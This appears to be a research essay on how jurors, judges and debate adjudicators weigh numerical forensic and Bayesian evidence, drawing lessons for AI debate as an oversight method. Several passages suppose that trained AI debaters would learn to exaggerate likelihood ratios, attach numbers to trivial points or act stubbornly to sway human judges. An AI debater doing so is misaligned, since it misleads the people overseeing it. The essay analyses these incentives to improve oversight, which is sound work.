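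People can misread an error rate just as they misread a match probability. If a laboratory reports a false match in 1 of every 1,000 comparisons between samples that don't match, they can wrongly conclude that only 1 in 1,000 of its reported matches is false. Suppose the police find a suspect by searching a DNA database, and the prior odds that he left the sample are 1 to 1,000. The match multiplies these odds by 1,000, which makes them even, so there is a 50% chance that the match is false. If other evidence had already made the odds 2 to 1 in favour, the chance would be about 1 in 2,000.

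Deception limits the value of evidence in the same way. At O. J. Simpson's murder trial, the defence claimed that the police had planted some of the blood. Koehler points out that a juror who thought there was a 20% chance of this couldn't give the blood a likelihood ratio above 5 for whether Simpson had been at the scene, however rare the DNA profile was. Similarly, if there is a 10% chance that an AI debater would have produced the same apparent evidence for a false answer, the judge shouldn't multiply the odds by more than 10, whatever ratio the debater states.

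### A DNA match against an alibi

Even a very small risk of error matters when other evidence strongly contradicts a DNA match. In 1993 an Oklahoma jury convicted Timothy Durham of rape, although eleven witnesses placed him in another state. The victim had identified him, an expert had testified that his hair was similar to hair from the scene, and a laboratory had reported a DNA match. Later tests showed that the match was false, and Durham left prison in 1997. The laboratory had failed to separate the victim's DNA from the attacker's, and the mixture happened to look like Durham's profile.

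Ribeiro, Tangen and McKimmie tested whether people would ignore an alibi after hearing a large likelihood ratio. In two experiments, 591 and 584 participants read about a murder and DNA from under the victim's fingernails. Some learned that the DNA evidence against a suspect had a likelihood ratio of 5,500 or, in the second experiment, 5.5 million. Others learned only that the analysis was still under way.

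Each participant also read one of six alibis. In the weakest, the suspect at first couldn't remember where he had been, then said he had gone for a walk. In the strongest, he was a groomsman at a wedding overseas, and border records and time-stamped photographs confirmed it. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was that the DNA was his, that he was guilty, and that the DNA analysis could contain an error.

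Ratings of guilt fell as the alibi became stronger, and they fell more steeply among people who had heard a likelihood ratio. Most of that difference came from the wedding alibi. The researchers had expected the ratio to make people insensitive to the alibi. People also thought an error in the DNA analysis was more likely when the alibi was stronger, which is sensible, because a convincing alibi makes it more likely that the match is false.

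Ribeiro and colleagues found it troubling that the larger ratio had no more effect than the smaller one. But a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 reduces the two stated ratios to effective values of about 850 and 1,000.

The same allowance for error makes it hard to tell whether people in another experiment believed DNA evidence too readily. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Scurich and John in which the other evidence against a defendant was weak. After people heard of a DNA match with a probability of 1 in 200 million, the share willing to convict rose from 3% to 27%, and the average estimated probability of guilt rose from 16% to 61%. Ribeiro and colleagues took this to suggest that DNA may convince people too easily. But the change in the average corresponds to an effective likelihood ratio of only about 8, which would be right if an innocent man had roughly a one in eight chance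 of facing such evidence.

### Telling jurors about error rates

In *Error Rates, Likelihood Ratios, and Jury Evaluation of Forensic Evidence*, Garrett, Crozier and Grady (2020) tested whether information about errors changes verdicts. They had 897 people read about a convenience-store robbery. The only evidence linking the defendant to the crime was a fingerprint for some participants and a voice recording for others. The expert either declared a definite identification or gave a likelihood ratio, and the judge's instructions either mentioned error rates or didn't.

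The odds of a guilty vote were about seven times as high with fingerprint evidence as with voice evidence. Garrett and colleagues found that information about error rates led to fewer guilty votes when a fingerprint expert claimed a definite identification, but they found no such reduction when the expert gave a likelihood ratio.

One explanation is that the likelihood ratio had already made people aware of uncertainty, so they learned little from the error rate. Another is that people didn't know how to combine the two numbers. If a ratio accounts only for the chance of a coincidental match, factoring in the error rate can greatly reduce it, and a juror who ignored the error rate would give the evidence too much weight. We can't tell from verdicts which explanation is right, because verdicts also depend on jurors' values. Participants who thought it worse to convict an innocent person than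 to free a guilty one voted guilty less often. A debate judge who only has to say which answer is more probable doesn't have to weigh one kind of error against the other.

A debater who points out a possible error might therefore have to recalculate the ratio for the judge. If the other side states a ratio of 1 million but its test has an error rate of 1 in 100, mentioning the error rate alone may do little to counter the ratio. Adding that the error rate lowers the ratio to about 100 leaves the judge less to work out.

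### Judges and lawyers

Legal experience doesn't reliably prevent these mistakes. Dutch researchers gave fictitious forensic reports to criminal judges, defence lawyers and forensic professionals. The judges and lawyers understood likelihood ratios poorly, mainly because of the prosecutor's fallacy. The forensic professionals did much better but still made many mistakes. Participants generally thought they understood the reports better than they did.

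In a 1998 study by Taroni and Aitken, which Morrison and colleagues also review, people read excerpts from real trial transcripts. Criminal justice professionals accepted statements containing the prosecutor's fallacy 15% of the time, compared with 32% for forensic science students and 69% for forensic medicine students. But in *The interpretation of forensic conclusions by professionals and students*, van Straalen, de Poot and colleagues gave fingerprint reports to 96 students and 269 professionals in law and criminal investigation, and found no significant difference between the two groups' assessments.

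Researchers may have counted some reasonable answers as mistakes. When van Straalen and colleagues gave people a likelihood ratio of 5 million for a fingerprint, about 40% agreed that there was more than a 50% chance that it belonged to the suspect. The researchers classified this answer as the prosecutor's fallacy. Morrison and colleagues point out that these people could have combined the ratio with their own prior odds. They would then have been right to agree unless their prior odds were below 1 to 5 million.

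Professionals also struggle with the more basic task of telling a sound forensic report from an unsound one. In *The impact of institutional authority on forensic evidence evaluation* (de Roo, Stevens and de Poot, 2026), 133 criminal justice professionals assessed one of each and, on average, couldn't reliably distinguish them. Choosing experienced judges for AI debates may therefore help less than including an opposing debater who has a reason to find the flaws.

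## Do numbers crowd out evidence that has none?

Most court cases mix evidence that comes with a number and evidence that doesn't. A laboratory can estimate how rare a DNA profile is, but nobody knows how often a suspect has a friend who will give him a false alibi. Since 1970, lawyers and statisticians have argued over whether jurors who hear a number for one piece of evidence will neglect the evidence that has none. Judges in an AI debate could likewise neglect one debater's reasons if only the other debater has statistics.

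### The palm print on the knife

The argument began with a 1970 article by Michael Finkelstein, a lawyer, and William Fairley, a statistician. It was one of the first systematic accounts of how Bayes' rule could help to evaluate evidence at trial, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism*. *Trial by Mathematics* (Tribe, 1971) describes their imaginary case. Someone has stabbed a woman and left her body in a ditch. She had quarrelled violently with her boyfriend the night before, and he had hit her on other occasions. A palm print on the knife resembles his, but it is so incomplete that an expert can say only that such prints occur in no more than one case in a thousand.

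Jurors may not know what to do with that figure, because many other people in a city would have similar prints. But the print still counts heavily against the boyfriend when the jury adds it to the quarrel and the earlier violence. Finkelstein and Fairley suggested that each juror first decide how probable it was, on the other evidence, that the boyfriend had used the knife. An expert would then show the jurors the relevant row of a table like this one:

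| How common such prints are | Starting from 1% | Starting from 25% | Starting from 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 2% | 40% | 86% |
| 1 in 10 | 9% | 77% | 97% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91% | 99.7% | 99.97% |

The expert would supply only the likelihood ratio, and jurors would choose their own prior. Finkelstein and Fairley expected the table to surprise people. In an informal survey, it would have given most respondents a higher probability than they had reached on their own. This fits the psychological research of the time, which, as Thompson and colleagues note, found that people revise their opinions less than Bayes' rule requires. The method could also restrain jurors, since someone who started at 1 in 100,000 would see that the print raised the probability to only about 1%.

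### Tribe's reply

Laurence Tribe, a Harvard law professor, had drafted much of the *Collins* opinion as a clerk at the California Supreme Court. He feared the attitude "If you can't count it, it doesn't exist." He thought jurors would concentrate on whatever fitted into the table, making their verdicts less accurate.

His best example was the table itself. Finkelstein and Fairley had assumed that a guilty boyfriend would certainly leave a matching print, and that an innocent one could match only by coincidence. But a murderer might wear gloves or wipe the handle, and someone else might have planted the boyfriend's own knife to frame him. Let f be the frequency of such prints, g the chance that a guilty man would leave no matching print, and F the chance that someone framed an innocent one. Tribe's correction is then approximately:

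posterior odds = prior odds × (1 − g) / (f + F)

With f at 0.001 and both g and F at zero, the likelihood ratio is 1,000, and a juror who starts at 25% ends at 99.7%. If g and F are both 0.1, the ratio falls to 8.9 and the juror ends at 75%. Nearly all of the change comes from the risk of a frame-up. One in ten is a high guess for that risk, but even at one in a hundred the juror would end at 96%, with more than ten times as much doubt as in the table.

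Nobody in the trial would have evidence about g or F. Jurors could invent values for them, or take the 99.7% and try to remember that it was too high by some unknown amount. Tribe argued that putting numbers on some important factors and not others could cause more mistakes than using no numbers. Two experts had overlooked the possibility of a frame-up, so he doubted that opposing lawyers would reliably protect a jury from the same error.

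However, Tribe found the error himself and used algebra to show how much it mattered. He acknowledged using it, and said he objected to the formal use of mathematics at trial, not to mathematical analysis. A capable opponent in an AI debate could make the same correction, and would have a reason to. The difficulty would be getting the judge to give an estimated risk of framing as much attention as a measured frequency of palm prints.

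Tribe also worried about the number a juror starts from. One juror might say 50% because the police have narrowed the search to two equally likely suspects, and another because they know nothing. Even a good starting number can't just be multiplied by each new ratio. Suppose a robbery took fifteen minutes, some time between 3:00 and 3:30 a.m. One witness saw the accused in a car half a mile away at 3:10, and another saw him there at 3:20. Either sighting alone looks suspicious, but together they clear him, because they leave him no more than ten minutes at a time for the robbery.

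Numbers can also lead judges to focus on the wrong question. The 99.7% is the probability that the boyfriend used the knife to kill. It doesn't measure whether he meant to kill or planned it, which a murder trial may also have to settle. Similarly, in a debate about whether a company should adopt a new drug-testing method, the judge might spend most of the time on a measured error rate and little on whether the test measures the right thing.

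Some of Tribe's objections weren't about accuracy. He thought that asking jurors for an early probability of guilt would undermine the presumption of innocence, and that a jury shouldn't convict a defendant while announcing a 1 in 20 chance that he was innocent. These are serious objections to a criminal procedure, but they don't apply to a judge who only has to choose the more probable of two answers.

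### Awe of mathematics

Tribe also feared that people trust mathematics more because they can't follow it. At the 1899 trial of Alfred Dreyfus, a French army captain accused of passing secrets to Germany, prosecution witnesses used calculations to argue that he had disguised his handwriting in an incriminating document. One of them found four coincidences among 26 letters, gave each a probability of 0.2, and multiplied to get 0.0016, which is the chance of four coincidences in four attempts. The chance of at least four among 26 letters is well over half.

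Dreyfus's lawyer and the government's representative both said they hadn't understood a word of the mathematics. A historian of the case believed that the judges hadn't either, but that the scientific language impressed them. Tribe admitted this would be hard to verify. The judges convicted Dreyfus, but they might have done so without the mathematics.

Saks and Kidd (1980), in *Human Information Processing and Adjudication*, argued that excluding numbers leaves jurors exposed to the biases of intuition, such as the tendency to overestimate the chance that several events will all happen. They wanted to compare jurors who use numbers with how people actually judge without help, rather than with Tribe's ideal of balanced judgment.

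### R v Adams

An English defence team later tried to solve Tribe's problem by putting numbers on all the evidence. In January 1995 Denis Adams stood trial for rape. His DNA matched the crime sample, but nothing else linked him to the crime. He didn't fit the victim's description, and she didn't pick him out at an identity parade. She said in court that he didn't look like her attacker. A former girlfriend gave him an alibi.

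The prosecution gave the DNA match a likelihood ratio of 200 million. The statistician David Balding explains in *Probable cause?* (1997) that Adams's lawyers feared this would overwhelm the evidence in his favour. They called another statistician, Peter Donnelly, to show the jury how to combine all of it with Bayes' rule. The defence disputed the 200 million, and one illustration used 20 million instead:

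| Evidence | Probability if guilty | Probability if innocent | Odds of guilt afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | 1 to 200,000 |
| DNA match | 1 | 1 in 20 million | 100 to 1 |
| Victim doesn't identify him | 0.1 | 0.9 | 11 to 1 |
| Alibi | 0.25 | 0.5 | 5.6 to 1 |

The final odds give an 85% probability of guilt, which leaves substantial doubt. With the prosecution's figure for the DNA, the same calculation gives 98%. Balding reports that the defence thought odds as low as 3 to 1 could be reasonable. The probabilities for the alibi and the failed identification were only suggestions, and Donnelly wanted jurors to choose their own.

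The jury convicted Adams. In April 1996 the Court of Appeal overturned the conviction, partly because the trial judge had summed up the Bayesian evidence badly. The judges also criticised the method itself, holding in *Regina v Adams* (1996) that jurors should reach a conclusion by applying their "common sense and knowledge of the world", not a formula. They thought it artificial to give a percentage to one item of evidence in isolation. Jurors who agreed about how strong an item was might still choose different numbers for it, and the average of those numbers would represent nobody's view.

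At the retrial, the judge allowed the method again. This time the jurors received calculators and a form with blanks for their own probabilities. They convicted Adams, as the first jury had. According to the London Criminal Courts Solicitors' Association's summary, *R v Denis Adams (No.2)* (1997), the Court of Appeal ruled in October 1997 that complex mathematical theorems shouldn't be admitted in straightforward rape cases because they confuse and distract juries.

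We can't tell from the verdicts whether the method worked. Both juries may have ignored the formula, or some jurors may have used it and found 98% convincing enough. The court also didn't explain how jurors should use common sense to weigh a ratio of 200 million against an alibi. Balding conceded that almost everyone at first expects formulas to do jurors more harm than good, but pointed out that few can suggest a good alternative.

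The court's worry about artificial numbers applies to a debate with one judge, though its worry about averaging twelve people's numbers does not. In *The Limits of Bayesian Thinking in Court* (2019), the mathematician Meester thinks Bayesian reasoning can protect people from particular errors, such as neglecting the connections between items of evidence. But he considers it unfeasible to analyse a whole case this way, because it is difficult to assign actual numbers to the probabilities.

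### R v T

In *R v T* (2010), the Court of Appeal objected to likelihood ratios that the jury had never heard. The jury had convicted T of murder partly because marks at the scene resembled the soles of his Nike trainers. An expert from the Forensic Science Service testified that the marks gave "moderate" scientific support to the claim that T's shoes had made them.

*Forensic Science Evidence in Question* (Redmayne, Roberts and colleagues, 2011) explains how the footwear examiner arrived at that phrase. About 20% of the shoes in his laboratory's database had the same sole pattern, which gave a likelihood ratio of 5. He thought half of the relevant shoes would show similar wear, for a ratio of 2. He also assigned ratios for size and damage, and the four ratios multiplied to about 100. He then looked up the corresponding phrase on a standard scale, and left the calculation out of both his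 report and his testimony.

The jury did hear other numbers. Under cross-examination, the expert said that Nike had distributed about 786,000 pairs with this sole over about ten years, and that people in Britain had bought about 300 million pairs of sports shoes in seven years. Those figures suggest that the chance of a coincidental match in pattern was about 1 in 380, rather than 1 in 5. The comparison is rough because the periods don't match, but the numbers the jury heard were clearly worse for T than those the expert had used.

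The court allowed T's appeal. It criticised the expert for hiding his reasoning and ruled that footwear experts shouldn't use likelihood ratios because the data were too poor. It thought such ratios should be used only for DNA and perhaps in other fields with a firm statistical basis. A footwear expert could usually say that a shoe "could have made" a mark, and could sometimes go further based on experience. According to *T, Regina v*, the court also wanted these experts to avoid the word "scientific", because it would suggest to jurors a precision and objectivity that the field couldn't justify.

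Many forensic scientists, statisticians and lawyers signed a statement in response, and *Evidence evaluation* (2011) warned that people might read the judgment as a rejection of logical reasoning about evidence. Redmayne and colleagues agreed with the court about openness but not about likelihood ratios. They pointed out that "could have made" is true of every shoe that can't be ruled out, however common the shoe is. Jurors may assume that the prosecution wouldn't mention the shoe unless it mattered, and so take the phrase to mean "probably made". In an earlier murder case, a particle of gunshot residue in Barry George's pocket "could have come" from the gun, but it was equally likely to be there whether or not he had fired the gun, so its likelihood ratio was 1.

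They also defended the expert's data. The court had objected that his database held only 8,122 shoes, while people in Britain buy 42 million pairs a year. But a poll of a thousand well-chosen voters can represent an electorate of millions. Because the database consisted of suspects' shoes, it was arguably a better guide than national sales to what a different culprit would have worn. An expert who relies on forty years of experience is also using data, but nobody else can inspect it. The expert in *R v T* wrote down four ratios, so a second expert was able to check each of them.

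The court still had reason to worry about false precision. In *A Bayesian network approach to evaluating footwear evidence*, Kellett, Lagnado and colleagues (2026) question whether pattern, size, wear and damage are independent enough to multiply. They also describe a proposal to divide a sole into 16,000 squares and treat a scratch as equally likely to fall in any of them. Two matching scratches would have a probability of 1 in 256 million. British examiners generally don't use this method, partly because some areas of a sole are much more likely to get scratched than others. Kellett and colleagues suggest giving upper and lower bounds for the likelihood ratio, so the court can see how much the ratio depends on the choice of data.

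In a later DNA case, published by The National Archives, the Court of Appeal cited *R v T* when it rejected the argument that experts need a statistical match probability before they can give an opinion on what a match means. English courts have therefore sometimes preferred an expert's unquantified judgment to a number based on imperfect data.

### Experiments on the pull of numbers

When Thompson and Schumann (1987) surveyed the legal debate, a few American appeal courts had excluded statistical evidence because they thought jurors would greatly overestimate its value. Most courts admitted it because they thought jurors would weigh it properly. Some scholars agreed with Tribe, while others expected jurors to underuse statistics.

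Two lines of research outside the courtroom support Tribe. In *Does counting change what counts?*, Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2024) asked people to make trade-offs, such as choosing between an employee more likely to earn promotion and one more likely to stay. The researchers expressed one quality in numbers and the other in words or pictures, and varied which quality got the numbers. Across 21 experiments, people shifted towards the option better on the quality expressed in numbers. Chang and colleagues call this quantification fixation and attribute it partly to numbers being easier to compare.

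That explanation limits what we can conclude about debates. Participants had numbers for both employees on the same quality, so they could compare them directly. If only one debater gives a number, the judge has no second number to compare it with. The closest parallel is a debate in which both sides give numbers on one issue and use words on another. The judge may then decide the debate on the issue with numbers, even if the other issue matters more.

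Eriksson (2012) studied credibility more directly in *The nonsense math effect*. He asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to judge the quality of two research summaries, one of which had an added sentence containing an equation that made no sense in context. People tended to rate the summary with the equation more highly, although those with degrees in mathematics, science, technology or medicine didn't. The equation added no information about the research, so its presence alone must have impressed them. But these readers were rating the quality of research, not deciding whether a claim was true, and they had no opponent to point out that the equation was nonsense.

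The courtroom experiments suggest the opposite, since people who hear a likelihood ratio of 1 million often treat it as less than 10. Hans (2025), in *Juries Judging Science*, suggests one reason. Jurors build a story as they listen, rather than adding up the evidence item by item, and may disregard what doesn't fit. They struggle to see what a statistic implies for the story, so they may underuse it. Hans also warns that confusing testimony can lead jurors to rely on superficial signs of credibility. A probability could be such a sign, as technical language might be in an AI debate.

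The most relevant courtroom test of Tribe's claim is the pair of alibi experiments by Ribeiro, Tangen and McKimmie. A strong alibi mattered more to people who heard a DNA statistic than to people who heard that the DNA analysis was still under way, the opposite of what we would expect if the statistic crowded out other evidence. But the comparison group wasn't told of a match in words, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of the number. People with no DNA result may also have given low ratings of guilt from the start, leaving less room for an alibi to reduce them. The experiments therefore count against an overwhelming effect of DNA numbers, but they can't rule out a smaller one.

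### Attention without weight

Both findings could be true if a number makes evidence more noticeable or credible, but people pay little attention to how large the number is. An earlier review by Eldridge, which Morrison and colleagues quote, hints at this in reporting that jurors don't understand numerical testimony well, although they may prefer to hear it.

We can write this hypothesis as a formula, in which a measures the boost from having a number at all and b measures how much its size matters:

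effective likelihood ratio = a × (stated likelihood ratio)ᵇ

Someone who follows Bayes' rule has a and b both equal to 1. Suppose instead that a is 4 and b is 0.05. These are invented values, but they give results similar to the medians in many of the courtroom experiments:

| Stated ratio | Effective ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.1 | Too much weight |
| 100 | 5.0 | Too little weight |
| 1 million | 8.0 | Far too little weight |

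This judge gives a weak item about twice the weight it deserves and almost ignores the difference between 100 and 1 million. Tribe would be right that people overweight weak evidence when it has a number attached, and his critics would be right that people underweight strong numerical evidence. Debaters would learn to attach numbers to every point, even trivial ones.

But the boost in this example might come from the evidence itself, since a DNA match is persuasive even when described in words. In the 2021 experiment that compared three formats, the median effective ratio was below 10 whether people heard numbers or a verbal phrase. That is evidence against any large boost from numbers, at least when people consider a single item with no competing evidence. Most of the courtroom experiments couldn't show whether one side's numbers draw attention away from the other side's words, because they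 had no second expert who gave evidence without a number.

A direct test would give judges a case with two equally strong pieces of evidence, one for each side. One side, chosen at random, would state its evidence as a likelihood ratio, and the other would use words. The researchers would vary the true strength of the evidence from, say, 3 to 3,000. As a baseline, some judges would see both sides in words. If the hypothesis is right, judges will lean towards the side with the number by about the same amount whether the ratio is 3 or 3,000. The hypothesis would be wrong if judges leaned no further towards that side than in the baseline, or if their effective ratios rose nearly in proportion to the stated ones.

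If the hypothesis is right, a debater whose best evidence has no statistics may have to estimate some, as Adams's lawyers did. In the dispute about the crashed service, suppose a technician heard a strange noise from a server just before the crash. Nobody has counted how often that happens, but the debater who blames the hardware could say that the noise is two to five times as probable with a hardware fault as with a faulty update. If the noise is independent of the other evidence, the probability that the update was to blame falls from 87% to somewhere between 57% and 77%. The range is a guess, and the other debater can dispute it. But the judge can see that the noise matters even if it is only twice as probable with a hardware fault, and can ask the technician what it sounded like.

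## What happened when a public debate was argued in Bayesian terms?

Denis Adams's lawyers wanted jurors to put a number on every piece of evidence, but nobody knows whether the jurors did. In a public debate about the origin of COVID-19, both sides and both judges did produce such numbers. They all used Bayes' theorem, but their answers still differed.

### The Rootclaim debate

Saar Wilf, an Israeli entrepreneur, runs Rootclaim, a project that analyses disputed questions by multiplying prior odds by a likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence. He offers to bet $100,000 on its conclusions, one of which was that the COVID-19 virus leaked from the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Peter Miller, a programmer and physics student who had researched the question in his own time, took the bet. He argued that the virus had a natural origin and passed to people from wild animals sold at Wuhan's Huanan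 market.

The blogger Scott Alexander, who held the stakes for a fee of $1,000, describes the debate in Astral Codex Ten's *Practically-A-Book Review*. The two sides agreed on two judges: Will van Treuren, a pharmaceutical entrepreneur with a background in bacteriology and immunology, and Eric Stansifer, an applied mathematician with experience in mathematical virology. Each judge received $5,000 for about 100 hours of work. In each of three sessions, both sides spoke for an hour and a half and then answered questions for three hours. The first session covered the early cases. The second covered the virus's genes, with the biotech entrepreneur Yuri Deigin standing in for Wilf, and the third covered how to combine the evidence. Both judges wrote long opinions and decided in favor of a natural origin.

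The judges knew less than the debaters, as in AI debate, but they had far more relevant training and more time than most human judges of AI debates would have. The debaters were also unequal, whereas AI debate normally uses equally capable systems. Wilf said in his closing argument that Miller probably knew more about the subject than anyone in the world. Both sides seem to have believed their own case, and neither had been trained to win debates, as an AI debater would be. The debate is therefore better evidence about how judges handle numbers than about which numbers AI debaters would give them.

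### The estimates side by side

Alexander put the debaters' and judges' estimates into a common format and added his own. The table below groups his factors and converts them to base-10 logarithms, so each column adds up to its total. A value of 1 favours a lab leak by 10 to 1, and −1 favours a natural origin by the same ratio.

| Factor | Wilf | Miller | Stansifer | van Treuren | Alexander |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
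| Prior odds, if the lab had such a virus | 1.9 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Cases and animals at the market | 0.3 | −5.1 | −3.3 | −3.0 | −2.2 |
| Two early strains of the virus | 0 | −3.3 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| The virus's genes | 1.7 | −2.3 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Whether the lab would and could have made it | −0.7 | −9.0 | −2.5 | −3.3 | −0.8 |
| Other factors, such as a successful cover-up | −0.5 | −1.6 | −1.0 | 1.0 | −0.3 |
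| **Total** | **2.7** | **−20.7** | **−3.1** | **−2.5** | **−1.2** |

Wilf's total is about 530 to 1 for a lab leak. The others favour a natural origin: Alexander by 17 to 1, van Treuren by 290 to 1, Stansifer by 1,300 to 1, and Miller by about 5 × 10²⁰ to 1. Alexander warned that the analyses had different structures and that he might have made mistakes in fitting them together.

The debaters' estimates differ by 23 orders of magnitude. More than eight of those come from disagreement over whether the lab would and could have made the virus. Miller and Wilf both multiplied by 0.4 for the chance that the lab was doing this kind of research. Wilf then gave a 1 in 2 chance that it had a suitable virus to start from, while Miller gave 1 in 1,000 and also multiplied by a probability for each of six further obstacles. The market accounts for another five orders of magnitude, the genes for four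 and the two strains for three.

Wilf and the judges differed most over the market. The first five confirmed cases were all vendors there. Miller argued that a leaked virus could have surfaced anywhere, and that only about 1 in 10,000 people in Wuhan were vendors at the market. He gave a natural pandemic in Wuhan a 40% chance of starting at the market. Dividing 0.0001 by 0.4 gives a ratio of 1 to 4,000 against a lab leak.

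Wilf disputed both figures. He thought a leaked virus had at least a 1% chance of surfacing at such a large, crowded market, because later outbreaks elsewhere had begun in seafood markets. He put the chance of a natural pandemic surfacing there below 3%, since animals had mostly spread the earlier SARS virus to people at restaurants and other food businesses. Figures of 1% and 3% favour a natural origin by only 3 to 1. Miller replied that the later outbreaks had started in markets because infected frozen food arrived there. Judges can use Bayes' rule to work out how much this disagreement matters, but not to decide whether to base the figure for a leak on a random resident of Wuhan or on other seafood markets.

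The final odds depended heavily on the ratio each person used for the first cases. If Stansifer had used Wilf's ratio, his 1,300 to 1 for a natural origin would have fallen to 1.3 to 1. With the same ratio, Van Treuren would have favoured a lab leak by 1.8 to 1, and Alexander by 15 to 1. If Wilf had used Stansifer's ratio, he would have favoured a natural origin by about 2 to 1. In *COVID origins debate* (2024), Wilf argued that the whole case for a natural origin depended on the market. The numbers therefore helped to identify the main disagreement, but they didn't settle it. By the end of the debate, Rootclaim had raised its probability of a lab leak.

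People with no side to defend also differed. Daniel Filan, another viewer who did the calculation, favoured a natural origin by 25 to 1. Among his estimate, Alexander's and those of the two judges, the lowest was 17 to 1 and the highest was 1,300 to 1, a factor of 77 apart. A difference that large might not change a lopsided conclusion, but a factor of 16 is enough to turn a probability of 80% into 20%. The judges disagreed more than their totals suggest, because some of their differences cancelled out. They were about a factor of nine apart on the genes and a factor of 100 apart on the last group.

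Alexander concluded that applying Bayes' rule directly to such questions doesn't work, because there is too much evidence and it is too hard to quantify. He conceded that ordinary reasoning may be no better. If two people are each 99% sure of opposite answers, their odds differ by a factor of almost 10,000, but without numbers we don't notice how far apart they are.

### Cautious numbers against extreme ones

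In *Rootclaim's COVID-19 Origins debate results*, Wilf (2024) wrote that the contest had been unfair because his side, Rootclaim, stated cautious ratios and Miller stated extreme ones. Rootclaim looks for the best explanation of each piece of evidence under the opposing hypothesis, and it allows for the risk that its own reasoning is wrong. For example, the virus has an insertion of twelve genetic letters at a site that helps it infect human airway cells. Wilf said he could have put the chance of this arising naturally at one in a million, but he claimed a ratio of only 20. He said that when the judges couldn't tell who was right, they settled on "some average of the two", which favoured Miller.

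Suppose one debater claims that the evidence favours an answer by 10 to 1, and the other claims 1,000 to 1 against it. In base-10 log-odds, these are 1 and −3. A judge who averages them gets −1, or 10 to 1 against. The judge has sided with the more extreme debater without any reason to think that debater is more reliable. If the second debater had claimed 1 million to 1, the average would have been −2.5, or about 300 to 1 against. Exaggerating a claim a hundredfold shifts this judge's odds tenfold, so training would teach both debaters to exaggerate.

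Averaging probabilities instead of log-odds mostly removes this incentive. Odds of 10 to 1 for and 1,000 to 1 against are probabilities of 90.9% and 0.1%, which average 45.5%. Raising the second claim to 1 million to 1 lowers the average by only 0.05 percentage points. But the judge's average also moves just as little when the million-to-one evidence is genuine.

Miller replied that his most extreme figures were a parody. During the debate, Wilf had mentioned odds of 700 million to 1 for a lab leak, as the result of his calculation before allowing for human error. Miller answered with a slide that multiplied about twenty steps to reach roughly 10²⁵ to 1 against a lab leak. Some of the steps were probably dependent on each other, since a scientist who made one odd choice in designing a virus might well make another.

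Alexander had replaced Wilf's figures with the cautious ones at Wilf's request, but left Miller's unchanged. He apologised for this in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate*, writing that Miller had convinced him the extreme odds were "100% trolling". The −20.7 in the table is therefore a poor guide to what Miller believed. Before the debate, Miller had said he was more than 90% sure, which could mean a value as modest as −1. Not all of his figures were parody, though, because he argued seriously for the 1 in 10,000 at the market.

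### Whether the judges averaged

The judges don't seem to have averaged the debaters' numbers. The midpoint between the debaters' totals is −9, or a billion to 1 for a natural origin, and neither judge's total was close to it. Both judges' prior odds were also more favourable to a lab leak than either debater's, which no average could produce. Both agreed with Wilf that the evidence from the two strains favoured neither side. For the first cases at the market, they chose ratios of 1 to 2,000 and 1 to 1,000, much closer to Miller's 1 to 4,000 than to Wilf's 1 to 2. Van Treuren also counted the lack of early outbreaks in other cities as 10 to 1 for a lab leak, although neither debater gave it any weight in Alexander's table.

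The opinions suggest that the judges didn't base their verdicts mainly on the calculations. Stansifer wrote 30,000 words about the evidence before adding a calculation, which he included because it seemed fair after criticising Rootclaim's at length. He wasn't convinced that it was an appropriate way to estimate the answer. Van Treuren reasoned intuitively and did a separate Bayesian calculation, and was relieved when they agreed. He thought that Bayesian methods "maximize legibility, not objectivity", because people still use intuition to choose the evidence and values. These are the judges' own accounts, and people don't always know what persuaded them, so hearing "1 in 10,000" may have affected their intuitions.

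Wilf's complaint still holds in a narrower form. A judge who accepts the more convincing side's number on each issue can be misled if one debater has allowed for error and the other hasn't. On the insertion, the judges used ratios of 20 and 25, close to Wilf's cautious 20. If Stansifer had accepted a ratio of 1 million there and changed nothing else, his calculation would have favoured a lab leak by about 38 to 1, though he might well have rejected such a claim. Multiplying Wilf's 20 by Miller's 1 in 10,000 treated two different kinds of estimate as if they were the same.

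A judge could ask both debaters for ratios that allow for error, but there is no agreement on how much error to allow for. Alexander found Wilf's specific objections to the 1 in 10,000 figure unconvincing, and didn't know whether to weaken it to 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100 or 1 in 10. He eventually divided the strength of the evidence by four, because a natural pandemic could have started elsewhere in Wuhan, and then by five, partly because Wilf disagreed so strongly, which gave 1 in 500. The second adjustment rewards a debater for being stubborn, which an AI could easily learn to do.

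Wilf also suggested treating very strong evidence on both sides as a warning sign. If one item favours a lab leak by 10,000 to 1 and another favours a natural origin by the same ratio, either a remarkable coincidence has happened or, perhaps more likely, someone has miscalculated. Alexander lowered some of his own ratios for this reason. He added that people who search through many facts will find some coincidences, because among fifty features of a virus, one will probably look like a one-in-fifty coincidence. Debaters deliberately search for striking facts, so a judge in an AI debate should expect many of them.

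### Persuasion without a known answer

We can't score this debate for accuracy, because people still dispute the virus's origin. Weissman (2026) contests the evidence that the first human infections happened at the market and considers a lab origin much more probable. In *Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Weissman also objects to Alexander's use of Bayes' rule. Alexander left Weissman's earlier analysis out of his comparison because converting it would have taken too long, so the estimates in the table may look more one-sided than the full set of estimates. The economist Andrew Levin has published another Bayesian analysis, and *What do I think of this Bayesian analysis of the origins* (2025) discusses whether it should convince a sensible person that the virus leaked from a lab.

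A prediction market on who would win the debate started at 70% for the lab-leak side and moved towards Miller as the videos came out. A separate market on the virus's origin moved only from about 70% to 60% for a lab leak. Alexander suggests that bettors may have thought Miller was a great debater without thinking he was correct, though many of them may not have watched.

Alexander's calculation also shows how little a number can affect the person who produces it. His first version gave a natural origin a probability of 99.999%, but he planned to ignore that and keep believing about 90%. After he corrected some errors, the calculation gave about 95%, which he called a coincidence. If judges treat their own chains this way, a debater's chain may influence them mainly by drawing attention to particular evidence, and its final probability may hardly matter.

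Alexander proposed that Wilf train five people in the Rootclaim method and check whether they independently reach similar answers. That would test whether the method is consistent, but five people with the same training could all make the same mistake. To find out whether the numbers improve accuracy, researchers would also need questions with known answers and judges who hear the same evidence without numbers.

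## What do experiments with AI debaters and human judges show?

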